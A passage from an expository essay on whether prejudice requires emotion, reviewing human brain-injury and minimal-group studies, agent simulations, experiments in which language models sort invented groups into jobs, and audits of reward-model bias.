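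Other emotions have less predictable effects. *Emotions in Intergroup Contact* reports an experiment in which researchers made about 90 participants feel happy or sad and then measured their ethnic bias. When the mood was unrelated to the other ethnic group, happy participants showed more bias than sad ones, with average scores of 44.6 and 35.8. When the group itself caused the mood, happy participants showed less bias, at 36.1 against 43.8, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Sad participants had the higher score only when the group caused their mood, which suggests that unpleasant feelings don't always increase prejudice. The researchers say the experiment was slightly too small and ask others to repeat it.

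### Children with little social fear

Studying people who lack an emotion is a more direct way to test whether prejudice requires it. Many people with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, are unusually friendly to strangers and show little social fear. In 2010, Andreia Santos, Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and Christine Deruelle studied racial and gender stereotypes in children with the syndrome. They compared 20 such children, aged 7 to 16, with 20 others, according to National Geographic's *Williams syndrome children show no racial stereotypes or social fear*. The children saw pictures of people who differed in race or sex, heard short stories, and assigned good or bad features to one person or another.

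The children with Williams syndrome showed the usual gender stereotypes but not the usual preference for white people. Meyer-Lindenberg told Weaver (*Children who form no racial stereotypes found*) that this was the first evidence that different forms of stereotypes are "biologically dissociable", meaning that one can be absent while another remains. The study's abstract, reproduced in *William's syndrome* (Bownds, 2010), concludes that social fear plays a role in racial stereotyping but not in gender stereotyping.

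This result, often presented as evidence that prejudice comes from fear, supports that view for racial stereotypes. But the children still held gender stereotypes, which counts against any general claim that group bias needs social fear. If a lack of fear made people treat all groups alike, the children should have shown neither kind of stereotype.

The test also has limits. The children had to choose one picture and could not answer that a story fitted both equally well. The sociologist Aliya Saperstein, quoted in National Geographic, says the results therefore don't prove an absence of bias, and that the test may partly measure what children know about stereotypes in their society. A group of 20 is also small enough for a weak bias to go unnoticed.

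The missing fear may also not be what explains the result, because people with Williams syndrome differ from others in many ways. *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome* describes difficulties with social understanding and communication alongside the friendliness. Perhaps the children had not learned what others think about race. However, Medical Xpress' *When social fear is missing, so are racial stereotypes* (2010) cites earlier findings that children with autism show racial stereotypes despite severe social difficulties.

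Poor face recognition probably doesn't explain the children's weaker racial stereotypes, because it should have weakened their gender stereotypes as well. In *Dissociation of early and late face-related processes*, people with Williams syndrome identified the sex of a face correctly 67% of the time, compared with 91% for people without a developmental disorder.

### Damage to the amygdala

The amygdala is a brain structure that is important for learning what to fear. Brain scans had suggested that it also responds to race, though it is unclear whether the response is one of fear. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* re-examines the first such study, which Hart and colleagues published in 2000. They initially found no significant difference between the amygdala's responses to faces of the participants' own race and to other faces. In a second session the response declined,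 more so for faces of the participants' own race. The review points out that people may simply get used to familiar kinds of face more quickly.

Brain injuries can help show whether a region is necessary for a task, which scans can't do. In *Intact performance on an indirect measure of race bias following amygdala damage*, Phelps, Cannistraci and Cunningham (2003) studied SP, a 58-year-old white American woman. Surgeons had removed her right amygdala ten years earlier to treat epilepsy, and her left amygdala was also damaged. In a separate experiment, she learned that a blue square came before a mild shock and could explain this afterwards, but her skin never showed the usual fear response to the square.

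Phelps and colleagues gave SP the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people use two buttons to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In half the trials, white faces share a button with good words such as "joy", and Black faces share the other with bad words such as "bomb". The remaining trials reverse the pairings. Researchers treat slower responses to the reversed pairings as a sign of negative associations with Black people.

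SP was 693 milliseconds slower with the reversed pairings, while two healthy white women in their sixties were 273 milliseconds slower. But SP responded slowly throughout, which inflated her raw figure. Relative to the overall spread of response times, the slowdown was about 1.0 standard deviations for SP and 0.8 for the other women. On a questionnaire, all three expressed favourable views of Black Americans.

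Phelps and colleagues conclude that a person can perform normally on this test without a working amygdala, but they leave open the possibility that the amygdala plays some role in racial bias. It may help people acquire such associations, and SP was already 48 when she had her operation. She may also have found another way to do the task after her injury.

Later accounts of the case differ in how much they claim. *The social brain?* says that amygdala damage "does not remove race prejudice", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one patient. *β-Adrenoceptor blockade modulates fusiform gyrus activity to black versus white faces*, a study of a drug that affects responses to emotional faces, says only that the case suggests the amygdala may not be critical for implicit bias.

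The IAT is also a weak guide to behaviour. In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) combined studies that compared IAT scores with measures of discrimination, and found that the scores predicted behaviour poorly and no better than simple questionnaires did. Flaws in the research may partly explain this. In another meta-analysis, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) found that researchers regularly ignored measurement error, which can make a relationship look weaker than it is. Either way, we can infer little from SP's score about how she would have treated a Black job applicant.

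### Damage to the front of the brain

Research on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, shows how misleading a small study can be. Several of the patients on whom Damasio based his view that emotion guides decisions had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of this region. If group bias depended on that guidance, such damage should reduce the bias.

Prejudice at first seemed to depend on emotion. Milne and Grafman (2001), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions in humans eliminate implicit gender stereotyping*, used an IAT to measure how strongly people associated men's names with strength and women's names with weakness. Patients with ventromedial damage showed a much weaker association than healthy people or patients with damage higher up and to the side, but they gave ordinary answers to three questionnaires about gender.

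Milne and Grafman suggested that the patients had trouble automatically retrieving well-learned social knowledge. They did not attribute the result to a loss of emotion. A person with this retrieval problem might respond in a less stereotyped way whatever they felt.

A larger study then found the opposite. Gozzi, Raymont and colleagues (2009), in *Dissociable effects of prefrontal and anterior temporal cortical lesions*, tested 154 patients with penetrating head injuries, compared with seven patients in the earlier study. Patients with larger ventromedial injuries showed more gender stereotyping, while those with larger injuries in the neighbouring ventrolateral area, further to the side, showed less. Some of the original seven may have had injuries that reached both areas.

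The larger study doesn't support a simple account based on knowledge either. Gozzi and colleagues also examined part of the temporal lobe that appears to store knowledge about social concepts, and found that larger injuries there went with more stereotyping. The safest conclusion is that brain damage can raise or lower scores depending on the region. None of these patients lacked emotion altogether, so their results can't show what a person without emotion would do.

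### Groups with almost nothing behind them

Another approach is to remove the things that normally give people feelings about a group, such as a history of conflict or competition for jobs. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel did this in experiments he began publishing around 1970. He sorted schoolboys into two groups on trivial grounds, such as whether they had supposedly overestimated or underestimated the number of dots they were shown. The boys then divided money between anonymous members of the two groups and tended to favour their own group.

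Psychologists call these minimal groups. In some versions, a coin toss decides who goes in which group. The participants never meet, and they gain nothing from how they divide the money. Even so, some accept a smaller payment for their own group if it gives that group a bigger lead, a strategy called maximum differentiation. For example, a participant might give 7 points to his own group and 1 to the other when he could have given 12 and 11. His group gets 5 fewer points, but its lead grows from 1 to 6.

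More recent experiments do not use groups. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (*Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, 2025) asked 500 people in the United States to judge whether the number of dots on a screen was above or below a given value. Each participant then learned what another person or an AI agent had supposedly answered, and allocated resources to that person or agent. The researchers scored the choices from −12 to 12, where 12 meant always favouring those who agreed with the participant, 0 meant no favouritism and −12 meant always favouring those who disagreed.

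Participants gave more to agents that agreed with them. Among those who dealt with an AI agent, the average score was 3.5 when favouritism competed with maximising the total payment, and 3.0 when it competed with equal shares. The average was 1.3 when maximum differentiation competed with less extreme strategies. Individual scores varied widely, so these averages do not mean that everyone discriminated a little.

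Zhuang and colleagues found no clear difference between the AI and human conditions, although they had expected people to discriminate more against AI agents. Participants' trust in AI, familiarity with it and attitudes towards it were not significantly related to their scores. So general distrust of AI does not seem to explain how they treated the agents. The study did not measure whether participants briefly felt warm towards an agent that agreed with them or annoyed with one that did not.

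Statistical discrimination is unlikely to explain the results of these experiments. A participant can't infer anything about a person's abilities from a matching coin toss, though he might think that someone who gives the same answer as him has better judgement. Minimal groups are therefore useful evidence that people can develop a group preference without any information about what the group's members are like.

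The dot experiments do not show that the preference can arise without emotion. *Emotion and intergroup interactions*, a teaching page from Tufts University, describes an experiment in which DeSteno and colleagues (2004) used a fake personality test to divide people into groups. Angry participants showed an automatic bias against the other group, while sad and neutral participants did not. This supports the popular argument's view of people, at least for automatic attitudes. But participants in the dot experiments divided resources unequally even though nobody had tried to make them angry, so a bias in allocation may not need the same emotion as a bias in automatic attitudes.

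### Evolution and the choice of groups

Several psychologists have argued that evolution explains why emotion and prejudice are closely connected in people. Schaller and Neuberg (2012) link prejudices to how people detect threats. On such accounts, signs of disease prompt disgust and avoidance, while signs of violence prompt fear. These responses can be mistaken, but they could still have helped our ancestors survive if missing a real danger was more harmful than avoiding a harmless stranger.

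If this is right, people should feel differently about groups they associate with different threats. Cottrell and Neuberg tested this prediction in *Different emotional reactions to different groups* (2005) and found that groups which seemed to pose similar threats also aroused similar emotions, and that general measures of prejudice often hid the differences between groups. For example, two groups might get the same low score on a scale of liking even though one arouses fear and the other disgust. The word "dislike" in the popular argument's first premise is therefore too broad even for human prejudice.

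A connection between threats and emotions doesn't explain which groups people come to see as threatening. In *Can Race Be Erased?* (2001), Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that people did not evolve to notice race as such, because our ancestors rarely travelled far enough to meet people of another race. Our ancestors did need to track who was allied with whom, so on this view people notice race when it seems to predict alliances in their society.

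Kurzban and colleagues tested this with an argument between two basketball teams. Participants saw photographs of the players, each with something he had said, and later tried to remember who had said what. People who sort the players by race will confuse two players of the same race more often than two of different races. When the players' remarks were the only clue to their teams, participants' mistakes depended more on race than on team. When the teams wore different colours, the mistakes depended more on team and less on race than before. The experiment measured memory, and people can classify someone by race without treating that person worse. But it suggests that people can learn which signs of group membership to attend to, and change their habits when another sign becomes more informative.

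Evolutionary accounts of this kind explain how prejudice arises in people, but even if correct, they would not show that evolved emotion is the only possible cause of discrimination. Tiredness causes many human driving errors, yet software can make driving errors without being tired. Likewise, the employer who picks westerners because of his staff records discriminates without fearing easterners. Studies of people can't settle whether other causes would be enough on their own, because all their participants, including SP and the children with Williams syndrome, have emotions.

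## Simulations and experiments with invented groups

A programmer can place an agent without emotions among groups that do not differ. If the agent still comes to treat the groups unequally, emotion isn't necessary for unequal treatment. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) described such a simulation in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*. Their agent repeatedly asks for help from a member of one of four groups. Its only aim is to get as much help as possible, and it doesn't know that members of every group help 90% of the time.

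### How an agent comes to favour one of four equal groups

The agent faces a bandit problem, the kind of repeated choice that Butlin thinks is generally not enough for agency. It can ask a group that has helped before and will probably help again, or try an unfamiliar group, which might turn out better or might waste a turn. Bai and colleagues' agent handles this trade-off with a standard method called Thompson sampling.

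For each group, the agent keeps a count of successes, a, and a count of failures, b. Both counts start at 1, before the agent has asked anyone. Together they define a curve called a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which shows how plausible each possible rate of help is, given the agent's experience. The mean of the curve is a/(a + b), so every group starts with an estimated rate of 0.5. Each round then has three steps:

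1. The agent draws one random number from each group's curve.
2. It asks a member of the group with the highest number.
3. It adds 1 to a if the person helps, or 1 to b if the person refuses.

A group with a good record usually gets a high number, so the agent asks it often. The agent explores because a group it has hardly tried has a wide curve and sometimes gets the highest number by chance.

Early luck has a large effect. In the first round, the agent is equally likely to ask any of the four groups. If it asks a member of the red group and that person helps, red's curve becomes Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67, and the chance that the agent asks red again rises from 25% to 40%. If the same person had refused, red's mean would have fallen to 0.33 and the chance of asking red again to 10%, even though the group itself would be the same.

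Now suppose that red's members have helped 20 times and refused once, and that the agent hasn't tried any other group. Red's curve is Beta(21, 2), which has a mean of 21/23, or 0.91. This is close to the true rate, while the estimates for the other groups are still 0.5. A number x drawn from red's curve beats all three of the others with probability x³, because each of the others is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of x³ over red's curve is (21 · 22)/(24 · 25), so the chance that the agent next asks any group other than red is

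1 − (21 · 22)/(24 · 25) = 0.23

or about 8% for each of the three. In most runs the agent would have tried the others a few times by this point, but its estimates for them would still rest on very little evidence.

The agent has nothing to gain by correcting those estimates. Red helps it nine times out of ten, and so would any other group.

Bai and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times, for 40 rounds each. The agent tended to concentrate on one group and rate it above the rest. When the researchers made it choose groups at random, it rated them about equally. When they gave the groups different rates of help, from 10% to 90%, it found the best group and estimated most of the rates accurately. So the false impressions came from selective experience. They were more likely when every group was good, because the agent could then do well without trying other groups.

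This agent makes group-sensitive choices but has no intrinsic group preference. With a few hundred records for each group, its estimates would converge and its favouritism would largely stop. It behaves much like the employer who picks westerners because of the staff records, but those records showed a real difference in how long people stayed, while the agent's records differ only because of whom it happened to ask.

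The researchers programmed the agent to keep its counts by group and gave it no other information about the people it asked, so the simulation shows what can happen once an agent sorts people by group, but not why it would do so. Luck determines which group the agent favours. Another run could favour a different one, and across many independent agents the four groups would receive about the same number of requests. Bai and colleagues accept that their model covers stereotypes held by individuals, not those shared by a whole society. They suggest that shared stereotypes might arise when people pass on their impressions.

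### The same choices made by people

Bai and colleagues recruited 2,404 adults for two online experiments to see whether people behave like the simulated agent. Participants visited the fictional Toma City, where they met members of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, they earned a cent if the person they dealt with helped their business. Some participants chose whom to approach, while a program chose at random for others.

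The first experiment had 399 participants in eight conditions. In the conditions that matched the simulation, participants who chose whom to approach went to their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favoured group five times. Afterwards, they estimated that members of the best group would help 86 times out of 100 and members of the worst group 42 times. Participants who met people at random estimated 93 and 76. Some of the gap in both cases probably comes from ranking each person's groups from best to worst before averaging, so the 44-point gap among those who chose should be compared with the 17-point gap among those who didn't.

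The effect was smaller in the second experiment, which had 2,005 participants. The estimates ran from 84 to 52 among people who made their own choices, and from 90 to 68 among those who did not. Other participants couldn't choose but saw the same sequence of partners and results as someone who had chosen, and their estimates ran from 89 to 54. The lopsided experience seems to matter more than the act of choosing. An assistant that learns from an employer's old hiring records is in a similar position to these onlookers, since those records mostly cover the people the employer decided to try.

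The experiments did not measure participants' feelings about the Tufa or the Weki, so the results for people don't rule out a role for emotion. The simulation is better evidence that emotion isn't necessary, because a program that only counts produced a similar pattern.

### Prejudice that spreads by copying

Agents can also pick up a rule about groups from one another. In *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018) simulated populations whose members decide whether to help others. A helper may get nothing back from the recipient, but may gain a reputation that brings help from another agent. In this simulation, a prejudice is an attitude towards outsiders, and agents with the same attitude form a group.

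In simulations by Whitaker and colleagues, cooperation and prejudice developed together, and agents directed their cooperation towards their own group. Populations in which agents dealt more with their own group had more of both. But cooperation rose and prejudice fell when agents could learn from the whole population and not only from a local part of it. Whitaker and colleagues conclude that prejudice doesn't depend on sophisticated human cognition and appears easily in simple agents. According to the Indian news outlet Udayavani, Whitaker told the press that machines able to identify discrimination and copy others could become susceptible to it.

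The agents have no emotions, so the simulation counts against the claim that prejudiced behaviour requires them. It leaves open whether prejudice requires evolution, because agents in models of this type usually copy strategies that have earned more, which makes successful strategies common. This is a form of selection, even though no agent is born or dies. The researchers also included prejudice among the attitudes an agent could have, so their results concern how prejudice spreads, not how an agent might invent it.

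*Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* (2022) describes a related evolutionary model in which stereotyping often made people too pessimistic about whether members of other groups would cooperate. Sudden economic crises made stereotypes more common and more negative. Under better conditions, positive stereotypes could evolve and cooperation between groups could flourish.

### Learning to choose partners by colour

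In 2021, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company, used reinforcement learning to train agents in a video game inspired by Hume's example of two people who must row a boat together. The agents saw coloured images, moved around and received reward for reaching apples. Nobody told them to sort others by group, and they received no reward for choosing one kind of partner over another.

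Six players, each purple or teal, stand on a riverbank and pair up to cross. A player in a boat can paddle or flail. The boat moves steadily if both paddle, but if either flails it hardly moves, and a partner who is paddling loses reward. Every player wears a badge, a small pattern of pixels that identifies it for one episode of two or eight races. An agent can see a player's colour straight away, but to find out whether that player paddles, it has to watch the player row and then remember the badge.

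The researchers calculated the expected scores of different strategies in a simplified version of the game. Two players who both paddle get 3 points each, and a player who paddles with a flailer gets nothing. If half of the available partners paddle, whatever their colour, an agent that always picks by colour and never leaves a bad partner can expect 12 of a possible 24 points over eight races. An agent that starts by colour but drops partners who flail can expect about 21. One that watches everybody and picks only proven paddlers from the second race onwards can expect 22.5. An agent that could have used what it saw therefore gives up many points by choosing by colour.

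Each learning agent trained among 20 bots, programs with fixed behaviour. Ten bots were purple and ten were teal; half of the 20 paddled and the rest flailed. The researchers used 11 mixes of bots to vary how closely colour matched behaviour. At one extreme, all the purple bots paddled and all the teal ones flailed. At the other, the colours were reversed. In the middle mix, half the bots of each colour paddled. The researchers trained 176 agents, one for each combination of mix, network design (four), episode length (two) and learner colour (two). They then tested each agent for 50 episodes among unfamiliar bots whose colour had no relation to their behaviour.

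To measure what the agents did, the researchers counted how often each one shared a boat with purple cooperators (pc), purple defectors (pd), teal cooperators (tc) and teal defectors (td), where a defector is a player that flails. They combined the counts in a discrimination index:

D = |pc − tc| + |pd − td| − |pc − pd| − |tc − td|

The first two terms are large when an agent chooses by colour, and the last two are large when it chooses by behaviour. For example, an agent that rowed 20 times with each kind of purple bot and five times with each kind of teal bot would score 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30. An agent that rowed 20 times with each colour of cooperator and five times with each colour of defector would score −30. An agent that picks partners at random will usually score between −10 and 10.

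Half of the network designs included a memory component that carries information from one moment to the next. The average scores were:

| Memory | Races per episode | Index in first race | Index in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Three of the four averages for eight races fall within the range that random choice would produce, so on their own they are weak evidence of discrimination. But they pool agents with very different training, and scores rose roughly in line with the strength of the link between colour and behaviour in that training. Agents from communities without such a link scored slightly below zero in the last race, while agents from strongly biased communities scored above zero, often close to the score of an agent that relies on colour alone.

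This steady rise surprised Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues. In their mathematical model, an agent should rely fully on colour even when its link to reliability is weak, since choosing the slightly more reliable colour always gives better odds. They suggest that the trained agents hedged because each episode included only five of the 20 bots, so the more reliable colour was sometimes the worse choice.

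### A stale belief, a taste or a habit

During the test, the agents from biased communities kept choosing by colour after colour had stopped predicting anything. This looks like the behaviour of the second employer, who kept favouring the westerner after the trial month. It would count as an intrinsic group preference only if the agents still chose by colour when they had better information or lost reward by doing so.

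The agents without memory meet neither condition. They cannot carry what they learned in one race into the next, so colour is the only information they have when they choose a partner. Choosing by colour also doesn't hurt their results, because purple and teal partners are, on average, equally good in the test communities.

The agents with memory are a better test, since they could have remembered who paddled. Their scores fell between the first race and the last, by 3.6 points in the two-race episodes and 2.2 in the eight-race ones. But none of them came close to choosing partners by behaviour, even though that would have earned them more. They could detect a partner's behaviour to some extent during a race, since they normally paddled but flailed or stopped rowing when their partner was a defector.

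If a person did this, we could tell her the facts and see whether she changed her mind, to test whether she still believed that purple players row better or simply liked them. This test is harder to apply to these agents. A single network turns images into movements, and training adjusted the whole network to collect more apples. The researchers did not build separate components for beliefs about players and preferences between them, so a tester has no belief to correct separately from the preference.

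The origin of the behaviour makes it look like an outdated belief, because it appeared when colour had been informative and was stronger the more informative colour had been. But its persistence makes it look more like a taste, and the agents with memory would do badly on Allport's test, since new evidence corrected them only a little.

Habit, as in the rat that keeps pressing its lever, seems a better description than either. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues make a similar comparison with automatic processes in the brain, which change slowly because they depend on past rewards rather than on predicting what will happen next. Researchers could test this description by training the agents further in an unbiased community. A habit should fade as choosing by colour stops bringing reward. If an agent kept choosing by colour through long training in which this consistently reduced its reward, the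 word "taste" would be easier to defend.

A teal player is left on the bank whichever description is right, but the difference matters to an engineer who wants to fix the problem, because giving the agent better information may correct a belief without changing a habit.

### Language models in a hiring game

The bandit agent and the rowers are far simpler than the systems that advise employers. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, tests language models in a later version of the Toma City game. The model acts as a hiring consultant for the mayor. In each of 40 rounds, it is given a vacancy and four applicants, one from each invented group. It recommends one applicant and is then told whether that person was a good fit. Every applicant has a 90% chance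 of success in every job.

The 20 jobs fall into four types according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers on competence only, childcare aides on warmth only, and janitors on neither. The model isn't trained during the game, so anything it learns about the groups comes from the earlier rounds, which remain in the conversation.

Wu and colleagues used a stratification index to measure how strongly each consultant sorted groups into types of job. The index is the average of 2 − H over groups and repeated games, where H is the entropy of a group's jobs. Entropy measures spread, and here it is 0 if all of a group's recruits have the same type of job and 2 if they are evenly divided among the four types. A group whose members all become janitors therefore contributes 2 to the index, one split evenly between janitors and lawyers contributes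 1, and one spread evenly over all four types contributes 0.

Random hiring gave an index of 0.25 rather than zero because each group gets only about ten jobs in a game, and ten jobs rarely divide evenly. People who played the game scored 0.84. Frontier models (the most capable versions the researchers tested in each family) averaged 1.39, about 65% above the human score, as the trade publication Tech Brew reported. The models' scores ranged from 0.89 for Qwen 2.5-72B, when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, to 1.83 for OpenAI's o3.

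In an example from Tech Brew, a model was told that one recruit had not made a good doctor, an outcome determined purely by chance. The model then stopped recommending members of that recruit's group as doctors and recommended them as janitors instead. Human participants also tended to repeat early successes, but less consistently.

The jobs each group ended up with varied from game to game. Wu and colleagues measured this variation across 30 repetitions of the game, with higher scores meaning more variation. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. When the researchers replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs with matching stereotypes, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.14 to 0.30. The models seem to have reproduced associations they already had about the real groups, while most of the pattern with invented groups seems to have come from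 chance.

This explanation fits Claude Sonnet 4's results less well when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Its stratification score was among the highest, at 1.79, but its measure of change between games was only 0.30, as low as one model's score with real ethnic groups. Wu and colleagues checked for existing associations by giving models 400 separate vacancies with no feedback, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.234 for stratification in the same mode. With 400 jobs, chance alone should produce a much smaller figure. The researchers consider the score low because they compare it with the 0.25 for random hiring in games with 40 jobs. Claude may have had some associations with the invented names, or it may have chosen certain groups too rarely for their jobs to even out.

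Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than older and smaller ones in every family the researchers compared. Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models give more weight to past results and so stop exploring earlier. Models that did better on BBQ, a widely used test of stereotypes in answers to single questions, did worse on this test, so a good score on single questions doesn't guarantee even-handed treatment over a series of decisions. The models all date from 2025 or before, so the trend may not hold for newer ones.

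### Changing the game and changing the reward

Wu and colleagues then altered the game to find out what caused the sorting. In two other settings, placing refugees in Canadian cities and assigning conscripts to army branches, they awarded no points and told models to aim for successful placements. The average scores were still 1.13 and 1.26, so the points were not responsible. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, also had little effect in most models.

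Lowering the success rate from 90% to 10% made more difference. When most choices fail, a consultant has more reason to try another group, as the bandit model predicts. In this version, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 when it wrote out its reasoning, but still scored 1.23 when it did not. When the researchers gave GPT-4o's jobs more realistic success rates, from 6% to 87%, it scored 0.82 without written reasoning and 0.60 with it, both much higher than random hiring.

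They also tested whether models would find real differences, giving each group a 90% success rate at its best type of job and 75% at its worst. After 40 rounds, the models named the best group for a job only 26% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Giving them 80 rounds didn't help. Wu and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, but the task was also hard. With four groups and four types of job, even a consultant who tried every combination equally often would see each one only two or three times in 40 rounds, which isn't enough to tell 90% from 85%.

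Describing the applicants in more detail reduced the sorting by group. In the refugee setting, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. The models apparently gave more weight to details that would matter in a real placement. But the researchers assigned ages and education at random. A model that sorted people less by ethnic group may therefore have sorted them by age instead, which the index for groups would not measure.

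The most effective change was a bonus for variety. The researchers told the models that the mayor would add 1/(1 + n) points for each hire, where n is the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. Suppose a consultant has hired three Tufas and no Wekis for jobs like a doctor's. Hiring another Tufa would bring an expected 0.9 points for success plus a bonus of 0.25, or 1.15 in total, while hiring a Weki would bring 0.9 plus 1, or 1.9. With this bonus, almost every model spread the jobs more evenly than random hiring would have, and more evenly than people playing for the same bonus.

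Telling models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, worked less well than the bonus. A general request for fairness doesn't specify what fairness requires, and a model might consider it fair to choose the group with the best record. The bonus is much less ambiguous because hiring from a neglected group earns more points. It also makes the consultant gather evidence about every group. The even hiring doesn't show that the models held more accurate views of the groups, though, since the bonus would encourage varied hiring even if a model's impressions were false.

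The results also bear on whether these models had intrinsic group preferences. Sorting the groups didn't lower the score in the original game, but it did under the bonus, and most models stopped. We would expect this if the models used the groups only to predict success. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept sorting them. It may have had some kind of preference for its earlier pattern, or it may not have worked out the bonus correctly, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

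Wu and colleagues point out that when groups really were suited to different jobs, the bonus made the models less successful because it penalised correct choices. An employer would need to know whether the groups differed before deciding to use the bonus, and employers often don't know this.

### Whether the models were imitating people

Language models learn from human writing, so perhaps they sorted the Tufa and the Weki because people do. Their training text may have included the first Toma City experiments, which Bai and colleagues published in 2022 using the same group names. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) give a reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, a study of economic decisions, they found that two language models tended to follow reports of what other people had done, even when the reports clearly did not reflect those people's preferences. They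 warn that scientific papers about human biases can become self-fulfilling when language models learn from them.

Models can also take on group attitudes more directly from text. In an experiment described in *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), researchers trained models further on posts by partisan US Twitter users, and the models picked up the biases in those posts.

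The change in favourites from game to game is good evidence that the models weren't just repeating an association between, say, Tufas and medicine. They could still have been imitating people in a more general way, by learning to judge a whole group by one or two of its members and then applying that tendency to groups they had never come across. The tendency could also come from how developers optimise language models. One of Wu's co-authors, quoted by Tech Brew, says the models are optimised to generalise from limited data, which is useful for many tasks that have nothing to do with people.

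The simpler agents sorted others by group without ever seeing human text. The rowers learned to choose by colour from images and reward alone, although colour had predicted behaviour during most of their training. The bandit agent formed false estimates of groups that had never differed, although its programmers had programmed it to count by group. Human writing may still explain why language models sort by group as strongly as they do.

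These experiments all lack the essential feature of Tajfel's, which is that the participants belonged to one of the groups. The consultant in Toma City belongs to none. *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024) comes closer, because it gives language models an identity and measures how they then respond to outsiders. It reports a bias against outsiders that persisted across models and measures, though in some cases the identity reduced a bias that the model already had. But it used political and gender identities, which are discussed extensively in the models' training data. In a minimal-group test, researchers would instead tell a model that a coin toss had made it a Tufa, then ask it to divide money between another Tufa and a Weki. Even then, a model that favoured the Tufa might be reproducing the behaviour of Tajfel's schoolboys as described in its training data.

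An agent that learns from scratch would avoid that problem, and the boat race comes close to providing the right conditions. Every learning agent had a colour, and in the middle one of the 11 training mixes, colour was unrelated to behaviour. Tajfel's schoolboys favoured their own group on grounds about as trivial as this. The agents trained in that mix showed no noticeable preference for partners of their own colour or the other. This suggests that reward learning doesn't by itself make an agent side with others that look like it, but the evidence is limited because only 16 of the 176 agents trained in that mix and the researchers were not looking for loyalty to a colour.

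## What audits of reward models find

The rowers' reward came from apples, but a language model's often comes from a reward model, which can learn the habits of the people whose choices it was trained on. Researchers audit a reward model for these habits by giving it selected texts and comparing its scores.

### How comparisons become a score

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the version for language models. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to question x, the probability that a reader prefers A to B is

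exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

The probability depends only on A's lead over B, d = r(x, A) − r(x, B), and is usually written σ(d). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices that people made. If y⁺ is the answer a reader picked and y⁻ is the other one, the Bradley–Terry loss for that pair is

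−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose the firm with the hiring assistant shows 100 readers an application from Peter Newman and two draft answers, and 70 of them pick the answer that recommends an interview. When the same application carries the name Piotr Nowak, only 60 do. If d is the interview answer's lead in points, the average loss is lowest when σ(d) equals the share p of readers who picked that answer. This gives d = log(p/(1 − p)), so the lead is 0.85 for Peter and 0.41 for Piotr. The difference of 0.44 points measures how much more the readers favored an interview for Peter. A real reward model rarely sees the same application twice, so it may learn only part of this preference.

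The score also depends on which readers the firm hires. Suppose 50% of western readers and 80% of eastern readers would recommend interviewing a certain eastern applicant. A panel with equal numbers of each picks the interview 65% of the time, which gives a lead of 0.62. If nine in ten readers are westerners and individual opinions stay the same, the panel picks it 53% of the time and the lead falls to 0.12.

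The training loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same question. Adding a constant to every score under one question therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so scores under different questions need not be comparable (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026). This complicates tests that change only the name in a question. If one answer scores 3.1 when the question names Peter and 2.6 when it names Piotr, the gap may be an arbitrary offset that has no effect on which answer wins. A tester should instead compare one answer's lead over another under each name. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, the paper by Demir and colleagues, reports that a released reward model scored the same answers higher under prompts that mentioned white or male people. The gap was larger for answers written for those prompts, which a constant offset can't explain because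 it would shift every answer's score equally.

### The people who compare

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers publish only limited information about the readers behind most reward models, and warns that these readers may not represent the people who use the finished systems. The readers also follow the developers' guidelines, so a pattern in their choices may come from those guidelines rather than their own tastes.

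Elle tested whose opinions seven released reward models match, using 493 questions from US opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to each question, and Elle converted the scores to percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

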